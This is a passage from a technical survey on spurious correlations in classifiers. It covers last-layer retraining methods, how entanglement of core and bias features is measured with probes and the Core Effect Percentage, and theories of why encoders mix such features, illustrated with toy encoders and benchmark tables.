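Refitting the head does not correct a bias by itself, because a new head fitted on equally skewed data usually relies on the bias feature just as much. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) showed this in *BiasFlow* with an encoder that Group DRO had trained on CelebA, with 86.3% worst-group accuracy. When they fitted a new head on the ordinary biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for an ERM encoder with a head fitted in the same way.

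Repairing the head's weights therefore works, but the skewed data and the average loss produce the bad weights. This agrees with the worked least-squares example, in which the biased head was the best possible one for its training data.

The encoder still affects how much bias a head picks up. Deng and colleagues added a penalty to Group DRO training that pulled together the average features of the groups within each class. A new head fitted on the same biased data then scored 64.1%, compared with 40.7% without the penalty. So an encoder can allow a head that ignores the bias feature and still make that feature easy to use.

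### Finding the minority without group labels

Recent methods try to find minority examples from the geometry of the features. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), which looks for examples that lie closer to another class's mean than to their own class's mean.

The model of Puli and colleagues has a perfect core feature and a bias feature B times as large. If the bias feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the class means are at ±1 on the core feature and ±(2p − 1)B on the bias feature. A minority example is closer to the wrong mean when (2p − 1)B² exceeds 1. At p = 0.95, B only has to exceed about 1.05. If B is smaller, NSF cannot find the minority in this way.

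CHORD, from a team with several of the same researchers, looks for minority examples in other networks' features as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, describe these steps, none of which uses group labels:

1. Run the validation images through the biased network's frozen encoder and several other pretrained encoders, such as CLIP and DINO.
2. In each set of features, divide every class into examples that are closest to their own class's mean and *outliers* that are closer to another's.
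3. Return to the biased network's features and learn a rescaling that shrinks the difference between the two parts of each class. Keep the outliers that move back to their own class.
4. Fit a new head on equal numbers of these examples and ordinary ones, and sample an outlier more often if several encoders point to it.

Li and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
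|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| DFR | Fitting the head | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training the network | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CHORD matches DFR on three datasets, but its ten-point lead on CivilComments probably comes from a difference in dataset versions. The figures for AFR, DFR and Group DRO are for the 16-group version, while those for NSF and CHORD look like results for the easier four-group version, on which LaBonte and colleagues measured 81.8% for DFR.

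Class balancing alone reached 92.6% on Waterbirds and 80.4% on CivilComments, so searching for minority examples adds little on either. The search adds much more on CelebA and MultiNLI, where class balancing reached 73.7% and 64.7%. On CelebA, using only the biased network's own features gave 84.3%, and replacing the other encoders' divisions with random ones lowered CHORD's accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%. The other encoders therefore provide useful information about which examples to use.

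CHORD also raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where Group DRO reached 74.5%.

At test time, CHORD rescales each of the encoder's features and then applies the new linear head, which is equivalent to applying a single linear head with different weights. So on CelebA, a head that roughly matches DFR can be found without group labels, provided that the core features can be recovered from the frozen encoder, a condition that Li and colleagues state.

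## What does it mean for features to be entangled, and how is it measured?

Whether a new head can recover the core feature depends on how the encoder combines core and bias features. Papers call this combination *entanglement*, but they don't all define it the same way. Chew and Wang call a single entry of the feature vector, or *unit*, entangled if it responds to both the core and the bias part of the input. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) calls two concepts entangled if their directions in feature space nearly coincide. An encoder can be entangled in either sense and still let a new head recover the core feature.

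### Four encoders

As before, c is the bird and s the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Consider four invented encoders:

- *separate*, with the two units c and s;
- *mixed*, with the two units c + s and c − s;
- *interleaved*, with the single unit c + 2s;
- *merged*, with the single unit max(c, s), the larger of the two values.

They give the four groups these features:

| Group | Separate | Mixed | Interleaved | Merged |
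|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −3 | −1 |

Retraining the last layer fully repairs a network with either the separate or the mixed encoder. The weights (1, 0) on the separate units classify every group correctly. The weights (0.5, 0.5) on the mixed units do too, because the background cancels and leaves c.

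As with the earlier c + 3s, the classes alternate along the interleaved feature, so a linear head gets at most three of the four groups right. Logistic regression on balanced data gets only two right. It gives the feature a positive weight and sets the constant to zero, so the score has the same sign as the background s, and both minority groups are misclassified. A nonlinear head can still recover c by taking s from the sign of the feature and subtracting 2s.

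Even a nonlinear head fails with the merged feature, because the feature equals 1 for both groups of waterbirds and for landbirds on water. A head that predicts "waterbird" at 1 misclassifies every landbird on water, and one that predicts "landbird" at 1 misclassifies every waterbird, so only changing the encoder can help.

Noise can make mixing harmful even when a linear head could undo it in principle. Suppose two units output s + 0.1c and s − 0.1c, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Without the noise, the weights (5, −5) would recover c exactly. With the noise, the same weights raise its standard deviation to 0.71, and accuracy falls to 92%. If separate units encoded s and c with equally strong noise, accuracy could be almost 100%. A penalty on large weights also makes this solution harder to learn.

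### Inspecting single units

The most direct way to look for entanglement is to examine units one at a time. Just before its final averaging step, a convolutional network has a value for each unit at each position in the image. A heat map of one unit's values, drawn over the image, shows where that unit responds.

Le and colleagues used such maps to sort units into core-only, bias-only and mixed types. They searched for bias-only units among those with zero weight in the retrained head, and for core-only units among those with large weights.

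Inspecting individual units can distinguish the encoder with separate units from the other three, but it can't reliably distinguish those three from each other, because all their units respond to both bird and background. Whether a head can cancel the background depends on how the units combine, and a map of a single unit doesn't show that. A map also shows where a unit responds but not which property it responds to. For example, a unit that highlights the bird may be responding to its size.

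Maps don't help when both features occupy the same pixels, as a digit and its colour do. For these cases, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a class-selectivity index, which measures how strongly a unit responds to the class in test data without the spurious correlation. A bias-selectivity index does the same for the bias feature. Both are computed per unit, so they also don't account for possible cancellation.

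### Core Effect Percentage

The Core Effect Percentage (CEP), introduced with the DFR results, compares the effects of swapping the core part and the bias part of an input x. Chew and Wang define it as follows, taking each replacement part from another image:

E_core(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different core part)‖₁

E_bias(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different bias part)‖₁

CEP = average over x of E_core(x) / (E_core(x) + E_bias(x)) × 100%

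Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The output f can be a single unit, a feature map or the network's final scores. Chew and Wang interpret a CEP near 100% as reliance on core features, near 0% as reliance on bias features, and near 50% as entanglement.

In the mixed encoder, switching either c or s changes each unit by 2, so both units have a CEP of 50%. The head with weights (0.5, 0.5) still outputs c, which has a CEP of 100%.

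For the merged unit, the ratio is 100% for waterbirds on land, 0% for landbirds on water and 50% for landbirds on land. For waterbirds on water, neither switch changes the unit, so the ratio is undefined (0/0). The average over the other three groups is 50%. CEP per unit is therefore the same for an encoder that a new head can repair completely and one that no head can repair.

The CEP of the final scores avoids this problem, because it measures the effect of the bias part after the head has combined the units. But it can't distinguish between features that no linear head can separate and a head that separates them imperfectly, and either could explain the 81.6% that Chew and Wang measured after DFR. One way to test for interleaving is to give the head a second layer. When they tried this, the CEP barely rose.

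CEP has two further limits:

- Replacing the core part changes everything in it, including properties unrelated to the label. A unit that responds only to the brightness of a photograph has a CEP of 100%, even if brightness is useless for telling cars from trucks.
- The two parts must be exchangeable. This is easy when one image sits above another, but hard in CelebA, where the signs of gender and hair colour overlap on the same head.

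Chew and Wang also use two measures based on location. The *Core Activation Percentage* is the share of a feature map's total absolute activation that lies over the core half of the image. The *Core GradCAM Percentage* is the same share for a heat map showing which regions influence the prediction. Both measures work without swapping parts between images, but the core feature must occupy a known region.

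### Linear decodability

The decoders in the earlier experiments are also called *probes*. On data with equal groups, the best possible probes for the four encoders have these accuracies:

| Property and probe | Separate | Mixed | Interleaved | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature, linear | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Core feature, nonlinear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Bias feature, linear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

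The linear probe for the core feature is in effect a new head, and it correctly puts the mixed encoder in the same category as the separate one. Worst-group accuracy should be reported alongside the average, because each 75% average in the table includes a group with 0% accuracy.

When a linear probe has low accuracy, the information may be absent, or the probe may not be expressive enough to find it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A nonlinear probe can distinguish the interleaved encoder from the merged one, but a flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Researchers check for this with control tasks. In the language-model version that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, the probe has to predict labels assigned to words at random, so a high score shows that it can memorise.

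Even if a probe can accurately decode a bias feature, the network may not use it. For example, suppose the core feature and the background are encoded in separate units, and the head gives the core unit a weight of 1 and the background unit a weight of 0. A probe can then decode the background perfectly, although the background has no effect on the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with sentence encoders trained on MultiNLI. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on their simplest encoder still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training data contained both tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same kind of encoder started from random word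 vectors, the probe's accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 60.1%. Features from an ImageNet encoder could likewise contain background information from pretraining, whether or not the head uses it.

Correlation in the probe's data can also make a bias feature look decodable when the encoder does not represent it. Suppose an encoder outputs only c, the bird type. If bird and background match in 95% of the images, a probe can use c to predict the background with 95% accuracy. On balanced data, the same probe would score 50%.

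In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in a skin-cancer classifier. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma images used to audit the network, whose training images did not contain the artifact. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the total probe score rose to as much as 12%, although the network had not changed.

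Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the candidate concepts and the label together and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's features each one explains. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the lens throughout. ICON is also linear, so it can miss a concept the encoder represents nonlinearly.

A network can also use information that probes decode only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. These networks keep a feature vector for each image patch. In the middle layers, the vectors for object patches influenced the answer even though probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but the vectors for those patches no longer influenced the answer.

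### The angle between probe directions

A linear probe also has a direction, given by its weight vector. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fits one probe for the label and one for the shortcut, with weights w_c and w_s, and defines *Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement* (CDRE) as the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

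CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

The measure is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line. The idea is that a shortcut can be easy to decode yet do little harm if its direction is far from the one that determines the label. Singh reports one such shortcut, a speaker name placed before each sentence.

On balanced data, CDRE works well for the four encoders. It is 0 for separate units. It is also 0 for mixed units, where the probe weights are (0.5, 0.5) for the bird and (0.5, −0.5) for the background. The interleaved and merged encoders each have a single unit, and any two probes that use it lie on the same line, so both encoders score 1.

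A small change to the encoder breaks the pattern. If the units are c and c + s, the probes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and CDRE is 0.71, but a linear head can still recover either feature exactly. The angle between the probes depends on how the encoder mixes the features across its units, and a linear head can undo any linear mixing that loses no information.

The data used to fit the probes have an even larger effect. If the bird and background are encoded in separate units and have a correlation of 0.9, fitting the label probe by least squares with a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the weights (0.73, 0.23), the same as for the penalised head in the earlier example. By symmetry, the background probe has weights (0.23, 0.73). CDRE is then 0.57, whereas the same encoder has a CDRE of 0 on balanced data. Noise of variance 0.1 in each unit has the same effect without any penalty.

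Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even without noise or a penalty. They assumed that core and bias features occupy separate units and that the bias units alone predict the bias attribute perfectly. The maximum-margin probe on the bias units alone has a few examples closest to its boundary. If the core units can also separate those examples by bias attribute, giving the core units some weight enlarges the margin, so the maximum-margin probe on all units uses them too. The argument resembles the geometric skew argument of Nagarajan and colleagues, but applies to a probe instead of the classifier's own head.

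Some concept directions depend even more on correlation. Erogullari and colleagues start from directions that describe how the average features change with a concept. If separate units encode the bird and the background, with correlation r, these directions are (1, r) for the bird and (r, 1) for the background. Their cosine is 2r/(1 + r²), which is 0.99 at r = 0.9. In CelebA, the group found similar directions for attributes that often appear together, such as beards and moustaches, and attributed the similarity to correlations in the data.

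They then made the directions nearly perpendicular without changing the network. The adjusted directions still separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before. The same frozen encoder can therefore yield either a high or a low cosine, depending on how the directions are fitted. This matters for any test that uses the directions, because if the vector for one concept is entangled with another concept, a test of the model's sensitivity to the first also picks up the effect of the second (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024).

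Removing the penalty from the probe is not a safe solution. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse a least-squares probe along each principal direction of the features. Its weight there is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. If the features hardly vary along a direction, the denominator is tiny when λ = 0, so a trace of chance covariance produces a large weight. A positive λ prevents this. As λ becomes very large, however, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for correlated concepts gives the cosine of 0.99 again.

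They tested the effect on a small transformer whose correct output after an intervention can be computed exactly. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, but its directions were at 89.8° to those that best controlled the output. For a penalised probe, the angle was 28.9°. In the language model Llama-2-7B, they tried to change a person's predicted birth year by altering the features along a probe's direction. With the unpenalised probe, this had no more effect than doing nothing. A CDRE computed from unpenalised probes could therefore compare two directions that the network does not use.

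Singh fits the probes for the sentiment tasks on a balanced set of 100 examples, half of them with the shortcut, but does not report the correlation between the shortcut and the label in that set. Such a correlation could account for part of each cosine, but it would not by itself explain a rise in CDRE during training if the set stays the same.

### Removing coordinates and directions

You can also measure entanglement by removing whatever carries the bias feature and checking what else disappears. You can delete the unit s from the separate encoder without losing information about the bird. Deleting either unit from the mixed encoder loses some of that information. For example, if only c + s remains, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water both have the value 0. Removing the *direction* of the background probe, (0.5, −0.5), from the mixed encoder preserves the bird feature. The interleaved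 and merged encoders have only one direction, so removing it leaves nothing.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, made a comparison of this kind on Waterbirds. They ranked the 2,048 units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by how much more they responded to bird pixels than to background pixels, and fitted linear heads on the skewed training set:

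| Features given to the head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 60.2% |
| The 100 units most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| 300 units chosen in the same way after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| The label part of a linear autoencoder | 78.7% |

A rotation preserves all the information a linear head can use but spreads it over different units, much as the mixed encoder does with c and s. Since selection worked better before the rotation, the original units must partly separate bird from background.

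The autoencoder is a linear map that divides the features into a part for the label, a part for the background and a remainder. Its better result suggests that much of the mixing is linear and reversible. However, it was trained on data with groups of equal size, so some of the gain may come from that balance. The estimated upper bound for heads on the original features was 82.9%, but those heads were trained without a weight penalty. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% with a ResNet-50 also trained only on ImageNet.

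Removing directions is only as reliable as the probe that finds them. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the background probe has weights (0.23, 0.73). Suppose the original head uses only c. Removing the probe's direction from the features changes the head's output from c to 0.91c − 0.28s, so the head now depends on the background.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained language models. They first trained classifiers on data in which the bias attribute never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Then they applied null-space projection, which repeatedly fits a probe for the attribute and removes the probe's direction. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, accuracy fell to chance whenever the attribute and label were correlated in the probe's data. On a synthetic text dataset, stopping the projection when accuracy began to fall left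 the classifier more dependent on the bias feature than before.

These results undermine *amnesic probing*, which removes an attribute's direction and treats any drop in accuracy as evidence that the network was using the attribute. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a removal method on a clean classifier, to check that the method does not make the classifier depend on the bias feature.

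Removing smaller pieces and measuring how the network's own output changes can give a clearer answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) for a probe that detects truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depended on them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

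Removing features that ranked highly in both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features that contributed most to the probe's direction were mostly not the ones that determined the model's answer.

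## What shows that image encoders entangle the two, and what causes it?

Image encoders often contain units that respond to both core and bias features. Experiments on skin lesions, bird photographs and stacked images all provide evidence of such units. But in several of these cases, a linear head can undo much of the mixing. A correlation in the training data is one cause of mixing, but there are others.

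### Coloured patches on skin lesions

Le and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones. Coloured patches appear beside the lesion in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They report these test accuracies:

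| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR raised accuracy by 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch and lowered it by 17 points on benign lesions without one. These changes may have little to do with the patches, even though they look like a partial repair. The ERM network was about 65% accurate on malignant lesions with or without a pasted patch. It would have done worse on those with patches if it had treated them as a sign of a benign lesion.

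The accuracy is more likely low because only 12% of the training images are malignant, which makes the network tend to predict "benign". A head fitted on balanced classes loses that tendency, so it gets more malignant lesions right and more benign ones wrong. The mean accuracy of the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

After DFR, accuracy in both classes is higher on images with a patch than on those without one. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, while those on benign lesions were real. The new head could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut created by the balancing.

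The case for entanglement therefore rests on the heat maps. After DFR, the maps for some benign images still highlighted the patch, though less than before. Le and colleagues also used single-unit maps to identify core-only, bias-only and mixed units, and found that DFR kept some of the mixed ones. One of these highlighted the centre of the lesion when there was no patch, but highlighted the patch instead when there was one.

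A unit of this kind could resemble the merged unit max(c, s), whose mixing no head can undo. But heat maps are usually each scaled to their own maximum. If these were, a strong response to the patch would make an unchanged response to the lesion look faint. The unit would then be adding the two responses, and a head might be able to cancel the patch using other units. Le and colleagues illustrate each type with one unit and a few images and do not count the units of each type.

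They also report that 96% of the new skin-lesion head's weights were zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds, and conclude that DFR had identified many irrelevant features. The zeros are weak evidence for this, because the L1 penalty also sets some useful features' weights to zero when several features carry similar information. The skin-lesion head was also fit to only 240 images, 60 from each group, and with that many images the penalty usually leaves at most 240 of the 2,048 weights nonzero.

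### Removing the background from pretrained features

Darbinyan and colleagues tested more directly whether core and bias features can be separated. They tried to remove the background from the Waterbirds image features of three pretrained networks that had not been trained on Waterbirds. They assumed full knowledge of the bias feature, including a mask showing which pixels of each image belonged to the bird.

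Scoring each unit by how much more it responded to bird pixels than to background pixels, and keeping only the highest-scoring ones, helped somewhat with ResNet-50, as described earlier. The other two networks gave different results:

| Features given to the head | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Highest-scoring units | 67.7% (100 units) | 88.0% (350 units) | 79.8% (100 units) |
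| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| The 20 main directions of that part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Estimated upper bound | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. The upper bound comes from heads fitted on images in which birds and backgrounds were not linked.

RegNetY, a large convolutional network, has 7,392 units, and keeping 350 of them worked as well as the autoencoder, so its units seem to separate bird from background fairly well already. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, keeping 100 of the 768 units lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points, and keeping 700 made no difference. The scores also varied less between units than in ResNet-50, which suggests that most DINOv2 units carry some information about both bird and background, so deleting a unit would remove some of each.

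The autoencoder gets around this by forming new features from weighted sums of the old ones. Its training loss has four terms:

- the error in predicting the label from the first part of the new features;
- the error in predicting the background from the second part;
- ten times the error in reconstructing the original features from all three parts;
- fifty times a measure of statistical dependence between the first two parts.

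With DINOv2, a head on the first part came within about a point of the upper bound, and keeping only the 20 directions along which that part varied most brought it slightly closer. So a linear method recovered the birds best from the network with the most thoroughly mixed units. DINOv2 therefore resembles the earlier example of the mixed encoder, with units c + s and c − s, much more than the interleaved or merged one.

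These results also show that an encoder can mix bias and core features without being trained on a biased dataset for the task. The three networks learned their features in pretraining, before anyone fitted a head on Waterbirds.

### Average pooling

In a convolutional network, some of the mixing happens in the final averaging step, called *average pooling*. It reduces unit j's values Aⱼ(p) at the positions p in the image to a single feature:

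hⱼ = (1/P) Σ Aⱼ(p), summed over the P positions.

Chew and Wang measured the Core Effect Percentage (CEP) before and after this step in a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The training images showed ten kinds of object, each with a handwritten digit stacked on top. In 95% of these images, the object appeared with its usual digit.

Measured over each map as a whole, the CEP was near 50% for most of the 512 feature maps, so both the digit and the object affected them. At single positions, however, the CEP was often close to 0% or 100%. The same map responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and averaging combined the two responses.

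Averaging a map over its positions can remove information about the object. Suppose each map has two positions, with s at the top for the digit and c at the bottom for the object, each +1 or −1. The average is (s + c)/2, which is 0 in both minority groups because s and c have opposite signs there. If all units have this form, no head can tell the two groups apart from the averages, even though the bottom position alone gives c. If some units instead have −s at the top, their average is (c − s)/2, and a head that adds the averages of both kinds of unit recovers c.

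The 512 units respond differently to digits and objects, which gives the head plenty of degrees of freedom for this kind of cancellation. The core feature can therefore survive pooling, but recovering it takes a precise combination of weights, and the heads in this experiment were trained on only 1,000 images. That may be why the output's CEP reached only 81.6% after DFR.

Two further results support the diagnosis. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with learned weights for each position and kept the convolutional layers frozen, the CEP rose to 95.2%. This improvement does not seem to come merely from having more parameters to adjust, because retraining the whole last convolutional layer adjusted more of them and reached only 85.7%. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the learned weights gave no clear gain over DFR.

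Their evidence on nonlinear heads is less consistent. Adding a second layer to the head barely raised the CEP, which suggests that interleaving is not the problem. But it raised the share of the prediction's heat map that fell on the object from 70.0% to 82.5%, a larger gain than from retraining the convolutional layer. By that measure, a nonlinear head recovers quite a lot that a linear one misses.

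Pooling also cannot be the whole cause. Chew and Wang trained the same kind of network on images in which digit and object were unrelated. This network had the same averaging step, but its maps, pooled features and output all had a CEP near 100%. In this experiment, the correlation caused the maps to respond to the digit, and pooling then merged that response with the response to the object. Pooling does not explain entanglement in DINOv2 either, because its standard feature vector comes from attention between image patches rather than a plain average over a convolutional map.

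### Evidence for separate units

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that networks learn core and bias features in two separate subnetworks, and that a new head works because it reduces the weights on the bias subnetwork.

Their clearest evidence comes from networks trained on strings of bits, where the core feature depends on one set of bits and the bias feature on another. Each hidden unit's weights show which bits it uses. Late in training, the units fell into two groups, one with its largest weights on the core bits and the other on the bias bits. In a four-layer network, core units mainly took input from core units in the layer below, and bias units from bias units.

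As expected, refitting the head on balanced data reduced its reliance on the bias units. In one task, the average weight on the bias units fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the average weight on the core units fell from 1.53 to 0.57. Refitting on the original skewed data left an average weight of 0.16 on the bias units.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a reason bias units stay pure. A standard unit outputs zero when its input is negative. If its weight on every bias bit is larger than all its core weights combined, the bias bits alone determine whether it is active. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gradients on its core weights then average to zero, so the unit never starts to learn the core feature.

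For photographs, they could not read a unit's role from its input weights. They instead fitted one head to predict the core feature and another to predict the bias feature, and counted the units with large weights in each. The last column below is not from their paper. It gives the overlap to expect if the two heads had picked their units at random from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Core head | Bias head | Both heads | Expected by chance |
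|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

Each head gives large weights to only a few percent of the units, so chance alone would produce an overlap at least this small. Qiu and colleagues, however, take the small overlap as a sign of two distinct networks.

The overlap can also be small when the units are mixed. Suppose an encoder has two copies of the pair c + s and c − s. The core head could use one pair and the bias head the other, so they would share no units even though every unit responds to both features.

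The researchers also removed the shared units' weights from both heads. On Waterbirds, the core head's score (the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones) fell from 0.834 to 0.779, or from about 92% to 89% accuracy. The drop was smaller on the other two datasets. The core feature can therefore be decoded well without the shared units, which is useful for repairing a network, but the remaining units may still encode both features.

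The evidence for separate subnetworks is strong for bit strings and weak for photographs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data completely separate the two features, which real data may not do. A bird and a lake can share colours and textures, so a unit that detects a shared colour or texture may respond to both the bird and the lake.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) adds some evidence for separation in image networks. Its method removes whole neurons or filters from a biased network, chosen using only the original biased training set, and does not retrain the rest. The resulting smaller networks are less biased than the full ones. If every unit mixed the two features to the same degree, removing units would be unlikely to reduce bias.

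### Slow learning of the core feature

Even if the two features never share a unit, the bias feature can slow the learning of the core feature. Once a network has learned a bias feature that matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the initial gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its usual size. This is 64% at p = 0.8, 36% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.99.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the delay grew sharply once p passed about 0.8 and was longest when the bias feature was much simpler than the core feature. With unlimited new examples, the networks still learned the core feature perfectly at p = 0.99. With a fixed training set, slower learning led to a worse final result.

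The bias feature persisted in the encoder much as the head's weights on it did. After long training, a new head could still decode the feature accurately when p was high, but not when p was near 0.6.

This process leaves an encoder with a weak core feature and a strong bias feature, which is a different problem from entangling the two. More training or more minority examples may be enough to fix a weak core feature. In the experiments on stacked images, networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less affected, presumably because they already had features for cars and trucks.

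### Backgrounds that predict nothing

Units can pick up background features even when the background has no link to the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Contamination* for a network with one hidden layer. The cause is the units' on-off behaviour, which also keeps bias units pure in the bit-string theory.

Suppose half of the examples are positive and half are negative, and a background feature has the same average value μ in both classes. Consider a hidden unit that raises the score for the positive class. Only examples that activate the unit change its weights. At each training step, the positive ones move the weights towards their features, and the negative ones move the weights away from theirs. Early in training, each of these examples has about the same influence.

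If the unit were active on every example, the background would be pulled by ½μ and pushed by ½μ, which cancels. But a unit that has started to detect the positive class might be active on 90% of positive examples and only 10% of negative ones. If its activity does not depend on the background, the net pull is

½ × 0.9μ − ½ × 0.1μ = 0.4μ.

So the unit's weight on the background grows, even though the background has no predictive value. Linear units have no off state, and Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks avoid this problem.

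During training, the added background does no harm because it makes the units respond more strongly to the examples they already detect. But if a new kind of background makes a unit's total input negative, the unit outputs zero whatever the core feature is, and a new head cannot recover the core feature from that unit.

The theorem covers a test in which every background feature takes values of the opposite sign from those in training. Combining birds and backgrounds in new ways is a milder change, since the network has seen each background before. The theory fits better with the earlier result that a network trained only on grey backgrounds reached just 75.2% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images.

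Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the features of large pretrained networks of the same design, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The copies did about as well as the pretrained networks on ordinary test images, but on variants of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones. This shows that training a network to match good features is not enough for it to learn them fully. The result is only indirect evidence for contamination, because the copies could have done worse on unfamiliar images for other reasons.

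The effect must have been small in Chew and Wang's stacked-image experiment. Their network trained on unrelated digits had an output CEP of 95.6%, so the digits accounted for less than 5% of the measured change.

### Noisy core features

Whether ERM improves or damages an encoder also depends on how reliably each feature predicts the training labels. Ye and colleagues show that noise in the core feature affects the encoder as well as the head.

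A simplified version of their model has an encoder with a single output. Let k be the core signal, with variance 1. The label is k plus noise of variance v, and the bias feature is the label plus noise of variance u. Training on squared error makes the encoder's output proportional to

αk + (1 − α)s, where α = u/(u + v).

At test time, the bias feature s loses its link to the label and contains only its own noise. A new head can do no more than rescale the encoder's output, so if it amplifies the core signal, it amplifies this noise too. With the best scaling, the error that remains, on top of the unavoidable v, is

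N/(1 + N), where N = v²/u.

If the core noise is 0.1 and the bias noise is 0.3, the additional error is 0.03. If the two are swapped, it is 0.47, almost half the error of a head that ignores the input and always predicts the average. With the same encoder design, training a new head on the same balanced data therefore works well in the first case and poorly in the second.

An encoder with two outputs could keep k and s apart, and a new head would then remove the bias feature without loss. The general theorems allow many outputs, but they assume fewer outputs than input features, a linear network, and unlimited data.

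Ye and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping some of the labels, which makes the core feature less reliable. They compared new heads on two encoders, one with only ImageNet pretraining and one that had also trained on the biased dataset. In their version of Dominoes, training on the biased data improved accuracy by 6.7 points when the core feature was the cleaner of the two. As the core feature became noisier, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points. On the other two datasets, the change in worst-group accuracy was:

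| Labels flipped | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 10% | −5.5 points | +0.5 points |

On Waterbirds, training became harmful when 6% of labels were flipped, just above the 5% of images in which the background does not match the bird. This is close to the turning point the theory predicts.

Wrong labels could damage an encoder in other ways, for example by making it memorise them. Two results suggest that the comparison with the bias feature matters too. In Dominoes, making the digits more reliable while leaving the core noise unchanged also reduced the gain from training. And on Waterbirds, heads on frozen pretrained features scored about 93% at every noise level, even though they were fitted on labels with the same errors. The heads on the trained encoder fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. (These groups are defined by background alone, so the figures are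 not comparable with the usual worst-group accuracies.)

The standard benchmarks may therefore make encoders look better than they would be elsewhere. In the original Waterbirds, for example, the bird always determines the label. When experts often disagree about the correct label, as they may with toxic comments or difficult diagnoses, a clean shortcut could displace the core feature from the encoder as well as the head.

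### Hidden or lost?

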